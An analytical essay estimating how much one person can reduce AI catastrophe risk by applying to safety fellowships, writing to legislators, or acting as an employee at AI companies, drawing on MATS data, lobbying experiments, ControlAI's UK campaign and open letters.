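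The chain of replacements matters when someone compares fields of different sizes. In one set of simulations, people chose between a field with 1,000 people and 100 jobs and a field with 100 people and 10 jobs, with talent distributed the same way in both. When every replacement was counted, the larger field was the better choice 49% of the time. People who compared themselves only with the runner-up chose it 26% of the time, because neighbouring candidates differ more in a small field, so each person there looks harder to replace. Those who compared themselves with the weakest person who still gets a job chose it 53% of the time, much closer to 49%. The model assumes that employers always pick the best candidates and never leave a job empty.

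Employers can only partly predict from applications who will do well. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive rounds. A coding test helped decide who got in, but fellows who did well on it got no better ratings. These results cover only people who were admitted, and applications would probably predict more across the whole pool, where the differences are larger. But near the cut-off, selection seems to depend a good deal on chance, and some of the people who were rejected would have done as well as those who got in.

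### A shortage of people and a surplus of applicants

People who hire for AI safety regularly say the field is short of talent, which is odd if hundreds of people apply for each place. They disagree about which kind of talent is missing.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer people who need almost no guidance and, ideally, are recommended by somebody they trust. Many promising beginners therefore can't find work even where there is money to pay them.

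The organisers of a new residency for generalists (people who recruit staff, manage projects or run organisations) see a different shortage, of qualified people for non-research work. By their count, more than 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other kinds of work would train about 300. In their experience, an advertisement for a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, but one for other work may attract hundreds of applicants of whom often five or fewer meet the main requirements. They think extra researchers now add less than they used to, especially those outside the top tenth. The organisers were advertising a programme to fix this shortage, and much of their evidence is anecdotal, but they work with many of the field's employers.

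Some generalists don't believe that demand for them is huge. A commenter replying to Marais argued that if it were, people wouldn't have to do months of unpaid work to get a job. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. An employer in the same discussion said he wanted to hire generalists, but couldn't find a way to advertise for "highly skilled" ones without putting off the right people and attracting the wrong ones.

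A field can need more people and still have more qualified applicants than it can take on. Suppose a field has ten senior researchers, each able to supervise four juniors, and 400 qualified people apply for the 40 junior jobs. An eleventh senior researcher would add five workers, counting the four juniors. Another junior applicant would add none, and at best would take the place of somebody slightly weaker.

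MATS's record suggests that there is no shortage of people willing to mentor. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 round. It may have turned the rest away because they didn't meet its standard, or because it lacked the money and space for more.

"AI safety needs more people" can therefore be true of the field but false of a particular reader. An experienced research manager may have exactly the skills that employers can't find, while a first-year student almost certainly doesn't yet. But senior researchers all started as juniors, so training more beginners than the field can use today might ease the shortage of mentors in several years.

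### What one application changes

The estimates for a working safety researcher assume that the person gets into the field and adds to its workforce. A student who has only just read the message can assume neither. Take the 16 microdooms from the logarithmic model with 1,100 people, the 5.7% chance of a MATS place, and the sceptical student's guess that nobody else would have done 30% of the work:

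16 × 0.057 × 0.3 = 0.27 microdooms

That is about one chance in 3.7 million of averting a catastrophe. If we suppose a 30% chance of ever getting into the field, the result is 1.4 microdooms. The table also uses 4 and 0.04 microdooms, the ends of the range implied by expert opinion.

| Microdooms for a working researcher | After one application (5.7%) | Over a lifetime (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.27, or 1 in 3.7 million | 1.4, or 1 in 690,000 |
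| 4 | 0.07, or 1 in 15 million | 0.36, or 1 in 2.8 million |
| 0.04 | 0.0007, or 1 in 1.5 billion | 0.0036, or 1 in 280 million |

On these assumptions, a working researcher has 58 times the effect that an average applicant can expect from one application. Applying may still be worthwhile. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, 0.27 microdooms is about 2,200 lives in expectation, and even the lowest figure in the table is five or six. But these gains require years of work after the application succeeds. If a fifth of fellows leave the field, as the placement figures suggest, 0.27 falls to 0.22.

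People can apply more than once. If the attempts were independent, six of them, each with a 5.7% chance, would give a 30% chance of at least one success, but whatever weakened the first application may still weaken the second. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that about 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Of these, 15.2% made at least one mentor's list, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some had presumably improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so the figures don't show that reapplying would more than double a typical rejected applicant's chances.

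Students can also enter the field through programmes other than MATS. One part-time programme with a remote option accepted about 300 people in a single round. But the 2,000 to 2,500 research places expected in 2026 represent fewer newcomers than that, because some people take several. In Clay's data, 21.5% of alumni had done more than one fellowship.

A larger pool of applicants lets programmes choose better people, and MATS concludes that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it scores them. But this doesn't mean that unsuccessful applicants help. One more applicant improves the selection only by winning a place and doing better work than the person who would otherwise have had it, and the calculation already includes that gain. An applicant who doesn't get a place mainly adds to the programme's reviewing work.

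Bigger applicant pools haven't clearly produced better fellows. The average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, while applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. MATS, however, has commented that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability have consistently risen. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would keep the average flat despite real progress.

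People are much less replaceable on neglected topics. In a reply to *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, someone who works in AI policy said that many important questions have fewer than five people seriously working on them, even though the field is crowded. If nobody else would take up one of those questions for years, the 30% in the calculation could rise towards 100%, more than tripling the result. But a beginner may struggle to find such a question, or a supervisor who knows enough about it.

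Rejected applicants can also do useful work elsewhere. Another person who replied suggested that the author use their cybersecurity background to stop criminals from stealing AI models, which might be more valuable than most alignment research. Others can keep an ordinary job and spend a day or two a week on safety. The 5.7% doesn't include what these people contribute, but they might have done the same work without applying to MATS.

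### Will a first-year student qualify in time?

A student who starts a degree in autumn 2026 will probably finish it in 2029 or 2030, and a doctorate would take several more years. By then, AI systems may do much of the work that junior researchers do now.

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years organisations would want fewer juniors to carry out technical work. Some teams at leading AI companies said that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features unaided. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than beginners did, because they could recognise and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later.

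If that pattern holds, automation will raise the standard newcomers have to meet. The interviewees thought that choosing good research questions and checking the work of AI systems would become more valuable. People have usually learned these skills over years in the kind of junior job that is likely to become scarcer. A first-year student might therefore graduate without the experience that employers require, and with skills that employers no longer need.

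These were impressions from 23 conversations, not measurements, and the interviewees could be wrong about the timing in either direction. When a reader asked how accurate a similar 2024 MATS report had turned out to be, MATS staff replied that they had not formally checked.

The date when AI overtakes human researchers matters more for a student than for someone already in the field. The sceptical student assumed that this happens around 2033 and that human research adds nothing afterwards. On that assumption, a person already working in safety has a little over six years left, while the student, who graduates in 2029, has 3.6. The student has somewhat more than half as much time to contribute, so the 0.27 microdooms for one application fall to about 0.16. If AI overtakes human researchers two years earlier, the student has only 1.6 years and the figure falls to about 0.10. If it happens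 before the student graduates, the degree contributes nothing to safety research.

Human work may not lose its value so suddenly. In the comments on *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, one person expected automated safety research to still need a lot of human supervision, either because the AI systems would make mistakes or because nobody could be sure they were trustworthy. Another thought most people would do their most valuable work shortly before very powerful AI arrives, which would favour someone who qualifies just in time. A third disagreed, arguing that safety methods have to exist before anyone can apply them in a hurry.

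The answer also depends on the kind of work. The organisers of the generalist residency think safety research may be among the first work that AI takes over, and that motivated beginners can learn to run projects fairly quickly. A student good at organising people might therefore contribute more by helping to run a course or conference next year than by spending most of a decade training for research. A student much better at mathematics than at organising might still do better in research, but it would help to find out how soon they could start, because some part-time research programmes don't require a finished degree.

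## What does one message to a lawmaker change?

People who don't want to change careers can write to a politician, which takes minutes instead of years. A message might win a public statement of support, change the result of a vote or, through a new law, lower the risk of a catastrophe. The best evidence is about votes in American state legislatures, so it bears only indirectly on the risk of a catastrophe.

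### Three emails or 22 calls

If a legislator gets many letters in favour of a bill and then votes for it, the letters may not have influenced the vote. People often write most where a bill is already popular, and legislators from those places tend to support it anyway. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators hear from their constituents.

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran such an experiment in New Hampshire, using emails about a single bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews the evidence on contacting politicians, reports that an average of three emails made a legislator 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, or one changed vote for every 15 emails. Three emails may be a lot for a New Hampshire legislator, who represents only about 3,000 people. Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying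 work* (2009) quotes Bergan's conclusion, which called the effect "substantial".

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested phone calls instead. In 2011 a Michigan nonprofit was campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The researchers grouped the state's legislators by party, chamber, past votes and other characteristics, then randomly assigned them to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short case for the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator for free. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none.

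Each lawmaker received 22 calls, so that is one changed vote for every 183 calls. But 65 calls worked no better than 22, according to Bergan, who suggests that a handful may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents. If he is right, the first few calls had a large effect and the last 40 had none. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups, so it is unclear whether calls beyond the first 22 had any effect.

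Each experiment covered one bill in one state. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so even if the campaign had targeted all of them, a 12-point effect would amount to only about 18 votes. The Michigan bullying bill had few organised opponents and little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on issues that are better known and more divisive. AI regulation is now much better known than that bill was, and large companies lobby on it.

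*Talking to Congress*, a post by people who have run letter-writing campaigns, gives a more hopeful view. It quotes a 2015 dissertation's conclusion that members of Congress are "highly responsive to constituency opinion on salient political issues". But politicians can learn public opinion from polls, so this doesn't show that letters make a difference.

Outside experiments, people also choose whom to contact. *Preaching to the Choir* (Broockman and Ryan, 2016) found that people in states with one senator from each party preferred to contact the senator from their own party. Many real messages therefore reach politicians who were already likely to agree, and will change fewer votes than messages to politicians chosen at random.

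### Does it matter who is asking?

Experiments with lobbyists have had much less encouraging results. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual briefings on bills, and the researchers recorded how often legislators then publicly supported those bills, by cosponsoring them in the first experiment and by tweeting in the others. In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's staff also gave the same briefings to other legislators.

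| Who gave the briefing | How | Support without a briefing | Support with a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The staffer did, but the gain shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for differences between the bills. Legislators seem to be persuaded by facts from a neutral colleague but not by the same facts from an advocate.

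These results don't contradict the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments, because lobbyists use a briefing to explain a bill, while constituents who call show a legislator what voters want. Camp and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Yan, in which a call from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, but there was some sign that calls from constituents persuaded them.

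The citizen advocate's failure is still a warning to anyone thinking of writing to politicians who don't represent them. He was a disabled veteran lobbying on veterans' bills and had interned in the legislature. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in person, though he was a constituent of at most one of them. Few people who write to a politician about AI will get that much of the politician's time.

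Most of the evidence about the US Congress comes from what staff say. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staff said personalised emails influence the lawmakers they work for, though only 19% of those said the influence was large. Staff have an obvious reason to tell voters that writing works. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that staff gave less weight to form letters than to individual ones.

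A large volume of mail used to show that many people cared enough to go to some trouble, but *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) points out that technology has made it easy to generate. An office that receives 500 copies of the same form email may learn little more than that someone built a website that made it easy to send.

### From Michigan to Congress

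*Writing Your Representatives* includes a model of how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. To be cautious, the model assumes that a message has a smaller effect on a legislator than the experiments found. It then uses congressional voting records to estimate how often a shift of a given size would have changed the result. For Michigan, the median estimate is 17,000 messages, with a 90% range of 6,200 to 130,000.

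In a rough version of the calculation, 183 calls change one legislator's vote, so 17,000 calls change about 93 votes. The estimate therefore implies that one changed vote has about a 1 in 93 chance of deciding the result. In the model, messages are less persuasive than this, so close votes must be somewhat more common.

The model then scales the Michigan figure up to Congress by multiplying it by the ratio of the populations, and doubles it because Congress gets more attention. The median estimate for Congress is 2.2 million messages to change the result of one vote. Averaging the chance per message instead gives about 1 in 1.9 million, so 19,000 messages have about a 1% chance of changing the result. One message is about as likely to change the result of a vote in Congress as one Pennsylvania voter was to decide the 2016 presidential election.

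The scaling from Michigan to Congress is the weakest part. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, and doubling that gives 68, but the model's figure for Congress is about 130 times its figure for Michigan. The steps that the post describes don't explain the difference. A factor of 68 would give about 1.2 million messages instead of 2.2 million.

That discrepancy matters less than the assumption that a message's influence falls in proportion to population, which nobody has tested in Congress. The post notes that Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire, and that the Michigan experiment used about seven times as many messages per legislator. But campaigners and researchers decided how many messages to send, so the match doesn't show how many were needed.

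Members of Congress each received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, on all subjects, and probably receive more now. If 65 calls worked no better than 22 in Michigan, one more email to an office this busy could have almost no effect. But a member who has heard nothing from constituents about AI might notice the first few emails about it. The model's 90% range for Congress, from 810,000 to 17 million messages, accounts for uncertainty in its inputs but not for the possibility that the scaling is wrong.

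Most bills in Congress also never reach a final vote, so messages about them can't change the result of one. ControlAI reports that Americans have used its tools to send more than 195,000 messages asking for a ban on superintelligence. On the model's figures, that many messages about one bill would have roughly a 10% chance of changing the result, but ControlAI doesn't claim to have changed a vote. Spread evenly over the 535 members of Congress, the messages come to about 365 each, roughly as many contacts as a member ordinarily received in two days in 2013.

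*Writing Your Representatives* nonetheless recommends writing, and its argument doesn't depend on any single message being decisive. Valuing the time spent at about $26 a message, it estimates a median cost of $58 million to change a vote in Congress. Its author would rather spend $30 million on such messages than on more alignment research, but hasn't estimated what that research achieves.

### Ten thousand emails in Britain

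ControlAI has published more detailed results for the UK. It asks members of the UK's parliaments to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that the government should regulate the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 members had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

These figures come from an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The assessment discloses all of this and concludes that ControlAI is among the best places to donate for anyone worried about extinction from AI.

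It estimates that more than 10,000 emails from UK supporters won 5 to 10 signatures, or 4% to 8% of the total. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff and had not already backed the campaign went on to sign, so one such meeting won as many signatures, on average, as 500 to 1,000 emails.

The comparison makes the meetings look more effective than they were, because politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who don't. It also ignores the time involved. About three staff spent 16 months, or roughly 7,700 hours, on outreach to UK politicians. That is about 65 hours for each signature not attributable to the emails. If a form email takes two minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 of them take 33 to 67 hours. Per hour of work, the emails may have been about as effective as the staff, though each supporter spent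 only a few minutes.

The estimate of 5 to 10 signatures was made without a control group. Some of those politicians might have signed without the emails, which would make the true effect smaller. Emails might also have persuaded other politicians to accept a meeting, in which case signatures that the emails helped to win were attributed to the meetings.

The Michigan experiment suggests that the estimate isn't implausibly low. If all 10,000 emails had gone to the 650 members of the House of Commons, each would have received about 15, not far below the 22 calls in Michigan. A British MP also represents about as many people as a member of Michigan's lower house. But 5 to 10 signatures are only about 1% of MPs, compared with a 12-point change in Michigan. One likely reason is that Michigan's legislators had to vote on the bullying bill, while an MP can ignore a request to sign a statement.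 Publicly endorsing a warning about human extinction is also a bigger step than voting to protect schoolchildren.

### From a signature to a law

A signature commits a politician to very little. To affect what companies do, it has to lead to a proposal that Parliament passes and the government enforces.

ControlAI's campaign has reached the proposal stage. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, NC12, which would allow ministers to take powers to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm. Computer Weekly described this as a "kill switch". UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs from several parties as sponsors.

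The House of Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposed changes (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs voted on three amendments that day (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). They rejected one on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77. They also rejected one on hostile foreign powers by 258 to 151, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

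The Commons did not add NC12 to the bill. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had proposed a revised version by 21 August, according to the list of amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They proposed it for Grand Committee, where members discuss amendments but don't vote on them.

One more signature may make little difference in a vote. The amendments on 16 June lost by 178 and 107 votes, and only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs. If NC12 had faced similar opposition, ten more supporters would not have been enough to pass it.

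Signatures can still help by showing ministers that an issue has support in several parties. A minister who is persuaded can put a measure into a government bill, which usually passes. But ministers hear far more from the industry. They had at least 530 meetings about AI with AI companies or their allies over roughly the period of the campaign, according to the assessment, compared with about one with ControlAI, which mostly approached politicians outside the government.

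Even a law might not reduce the risk much. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but NC12 would only let the government give itself emergency powers through further regulations, and those powers would mainly affect data centres and AI systems in the UK. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. Britain could not use its emergency powers to shut down a model running in Texas. The law might limit the damage in Britain or encourage other countries to pass similar laws, but nobody has estimated how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

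### Two hundred thousand letters about the climate

Letters have been part of campaigns that ended in a law. In May 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law requiring the UK to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs (64%) signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. The assessment of ControlAI calls it the world's first binding national climate law.

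That is about one MP's signature for every 485 people who wrote, a better rate than ControlAI's emails achieved. But MPs sign such motions easily, and most already accepted that climate change was a problem. Friends of the Earth also had 120 to 150 staff, including 10 to 20 who worked on Parliament, and the support of a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Some of those 412 MPs would have signed without receiving any letters.

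Nobody can test whether the Act would have passed without the Big Ask. If the letters raised the chance of a law by 50 percentage points, which is a generous assumption, the average effect per writer was 1 in 400,000. This is about five times the model's estimate for one message to Congress, which is fairly close given how rough both figures are. If the government would have acted on fewer letters, one writer's marginal effect was probably far smaller than this average.

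The Big Ask is also a poor guide to how often letters succeed, because people remember it for its success. Zero Hour, a campaign for a further climate and nature law, has relied on pressure from constituents since 2020 and has won the support of 246 parliamentarians, almost twice as many as ControlAI. The assessment credits it with that support but not with a new law. Someone deciding whether to write about AI should give cases like Zero Hour at least as much weight as the Climate Change Act.

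### What can a letter-writer truthfully be told?

It is accurate to tell a British supporter that emails like hers seem to have won about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. Her own chance is zero if her MP has already signed. It is higher than average if her MP is undecided and has heard from few constituents, though even then her email probably won't win a signature.

In one published model, a message from an American has about a 1 in 2 million chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress, if there is a vote on the subject. Anyone who quotes this figure should add that it comes from two small experiments in state legislatures and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. There is no comparable model for the UK Parliament, where parties usually tell their MPs how to vote.

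Estimating how much a message reduces the risk itself also requires guessing what the law would achieve. Suppose Congress is about to vote on a bill that would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. A message that takes a few minutes to write and has a 1 in 1.9 million chance of changing the result would then avert 0.005 microdooms, which is a 1 in 190 million chance of preventing extinction. That would save about 42 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

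On those numbers, eight emails would do as much good as a research career at the low end of the experts' range. This is a reason to distrust the assumptions rather than to give up research. No such vote is scheduled, and nobody knows whether any single bill could remove a full point of risk. If the bill would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the chance that one email prevents extinction falls to 1 in 19 billion, and the expected benefit falls to less than half a life. That might still justify a few minutes of someone's time, but telling them "your email will help prevent extinction" would be very misleading.

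## Do stories of people who changed events show what others can do?

80,000 Hours answers the question "Can one person make a difference?" largely with examples of people who did. One is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet army. In 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system appeared to detect missiles coming from the United States. His orders were to report any attack. He thought there were too few missiles for a real one, suspected a computer error and didn't report the warning, which turned out to be false.

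A Soviet counterstrike could have led to all-out nuclear war, which 80,000 Hours thinks would have killed about 50 million people at first and billions more through famine. 80,000 Hours credits Petrov with preventing roughly a billion deaths and tells readers that he "probably saved your life".

If that is right, one person's act can matter enormously. A single true example proves this, but it can't show how often such acts happen or how likely a given reader is to perform one.

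### What if Petrov had reported the missiles?

80,000 Hours writes that Soviet protocol required a return strike once Petrov reported an attack. But his superiors would have had to believe the report, and the country's leaders would have had to order a launch. Some of them might have wondered why the United States would start a war with so few missiles. A different officer in Petrov's position might also have made the same judgement.

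Petrov's expected effect can be large even if we doubt how much would have gone differently without him. Suppose there was a 1% chance that reporting the attack would have led to a war that killed a billion people, and that half of the officers who could have been on duty would have reported it. Petrov's presence in the bunker then saved 5 million lives in expectation. That is a 200th of the figure 80,000 Hours gives, but still more than a million times what an average British doctor achieves.

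In other cases, the person may have had almost no effect. 80,000 Hours also describes Karl Landsteiner, whose discovery of blood groups made transfusions safe, and credits him in a chart with saving 10 million lives. In a footnote, it calculates 20 million by assuming that he brought the discovery forward by two years. It adds that these estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, and that speeding up the discovery might have had little impact, because most of the lives were saved much later, when far more people had medical care. If somebody else would have discovered blood groups before then, Landsteiner's work could have changed little, even though the discovery was one of the most valuable in medicine.

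### The officers nobody writes about

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended. Anyone looking for people who changed history will find Petrov, but not the officers who spent years in similar bunkers without seeing a serious warning, or the researchers who worked on cholera and discovered nothing. Petrov's story would be the same whether one such officer in a hundred had prevented a war or only one in a million, so we can't estimate those odds from it.

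80,000 Hours accepts that the people in its examples were lucky to be in the right place at the right time, but adds that it wasn't all luck. Nalin and Landsteiner chose to work on some of the most harmful health problems of their day, and anyone could have foreseen that a senior Soviet officer might face a high-stakes decision.

To check whether such choices help, we would need to count the people who made the same choices and failed. Suppose 10,000 researchers study the deadliest diseases, and two of them make a discovery as important as Nalin's. Another 100,000 study something else, and two of them also make such a discovery. Choosing one of the deadliest diseases then raises a researcher's chance from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. That is a good reason to choose one, although almost everyone who does will discover nothing comparable. But if a million researchers had studied the deadliest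 diseases and only two had succeeded, the same choice would lower a researcher's chance from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000, and a career guide could still include the same two success stories.

The selection of stories can also hide harm. An officer who used Petrov's reasoning to dismiss a real attack would not appear in a career guide as an example of what one person can do.

Petrov's position mattered at least as much as his judgement. A Moscow schoolteacher with equally good judgement couldn't have done anything that night, because they wouldn't have received the warning. His story is therefore better evidence that certain jobs matter than that individuals in general have power. But it is hard to pick those jobs in advance. 80,000 Hours itself remarks that becoming a Soviet officer doesn't sound like the best career for an altruist, so probably few altruists would have foreseen the opportunity.

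### Why employees may have more leverage

In AI, the people closest to Petrov's position probably work at the leading companies, whose staff know things that outsiders don't. Even invited inspectors can publish only part of what they see. For example, Anthropic provided internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

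In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that, without effective government oversight of these companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous.

Companies have leverage over their employees too, because they can bind them to secrecy or dismiss them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #190* that the company had not given a good explanation.

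Employees have the most leverage when many of them threaten to leave at once. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within a week, with a largely new board.

The employees' letter threatening to leave very probably helped bring Altman back, since OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. But investors were also pressing for his return, and Microsoft had made the threat credible by offering everyone a job. Nobody can show that the letter was necessary, or that it would have been enough without Microsoft's offer.

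An ordinary signatory made almost no difference, because the board would have faced the same threat with 699 signatures instead of 700. The people who organised the letter may have mattered much more. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman and then signed, may have too, though his influence came from his seat on the board. The employees clearly took part in something that changed the company, but people dispute whether bringing Altman back made AI safer.

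### One refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares he had already earned, which made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

In May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that former OpenAI employees could lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement promising not to criticise the company, and that those who signed could not even mention the agreement. Within about a week, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from that promise.

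Kokotajlo's contribution is easier to trace than one signature among 700. Because he had refused to sign, he could speak about terms that people who signed had to keep secret. But he didn't produce the change alone. Piper investigated the story, other people gave her documents, and several well-known safety researchers left OpenAI at about the same time, which drew more attention to the story.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. If so, the correction began around the time Kokotajlo left. His refusal may have prompted it, or the company may have been planning it anyway.

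The June 2024 letter, which Kokotajlo also signed, called on all AI companies to stop using such agreements. According to Engadget, the signatories also wanted protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public about risks. OpenAI had already changed its own terms, so the letter can't have caused that change.

Freedom to criticise an AI company could lower the risk of a catastrophe if a former employee reveals a danger and somebody acts on it, but nobody has estimated how likely that is. There is good evidence that Kokotajlo helped change OpenAI's exit terms, but the claim that he made a catastrophe less likely, though plausible, is much harder to support.

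### The employees who wanted a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement warning that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

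akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes a copy of the launch-day list, which has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. By that evening, about 4% of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, according to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

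Much of the attention went to the most senior signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Next Web wrote in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that "the names are the story." A public letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had attracted over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. That is more than 40 times as many, but few of them held a position like chief scientist at a company building the technology.

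Suppose the employees' letter raised the chance of an international agreement by one percentage point. Dividing the credit equally among the 1,134 signatories would give each about a 1 in 113,000 chance of producing the agreement. The marginal effect of an ordinary signature was probably much smaller, because 1,133 names would have led to the same headlines. Without Amodei, or without the people who drafted the letter and collected the first names, the letter might have received far less attention or not existed.

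One argument for signing is that it shows colleagues that others share their concerns, however many people sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Employees who privately worry about the pace may speak up once they know that colleagues and rivals agree. Google and OpenAI employees gave a similar reason for a letter on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that attempts to divide the companies succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand". A named signature could therefore influence a few colleagues even if it doesn't influence the government, while an anonymous one adds to the total without showing which colleague agrees.

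### What has come of the letter?

By early December 2026, the US government had not announced any effort to develop tools for slowing AI. It had taken some related steps.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and warn each other about serious incidents. Governments would probably need both the shared methods and the warnings to enforce a joint slowdown. But President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control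 of military SI*.

Six technology companies signed a safety accord with the White House in September. It allowed AI companies to agree on safety standards and called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, according to thezvi in *AI #188*. When officials met the companies again on 3 December, they set dates for hiring external auditors and adopting internal controls. None of the commitments reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns the pace of development.

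More than two dozen members of the US House of Representatives have joined a new group on AI safety. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both and cites an exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Politicians therefore had a strong reason to act on AI even if they had never heard of the letter.

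The companies have done somewhat more. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. In November OpenAI published figures on how much its initial training of models had improved over time and suggested using them to measure pace, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. This is the kind of technical tool the signatories wanted, although it came from a company rather than an international effort.

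The acceleration that the letter's signatories feared appears to have continued. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The letter hasn't failed by the signatories' own standard, because they wanted the means to slow development later.

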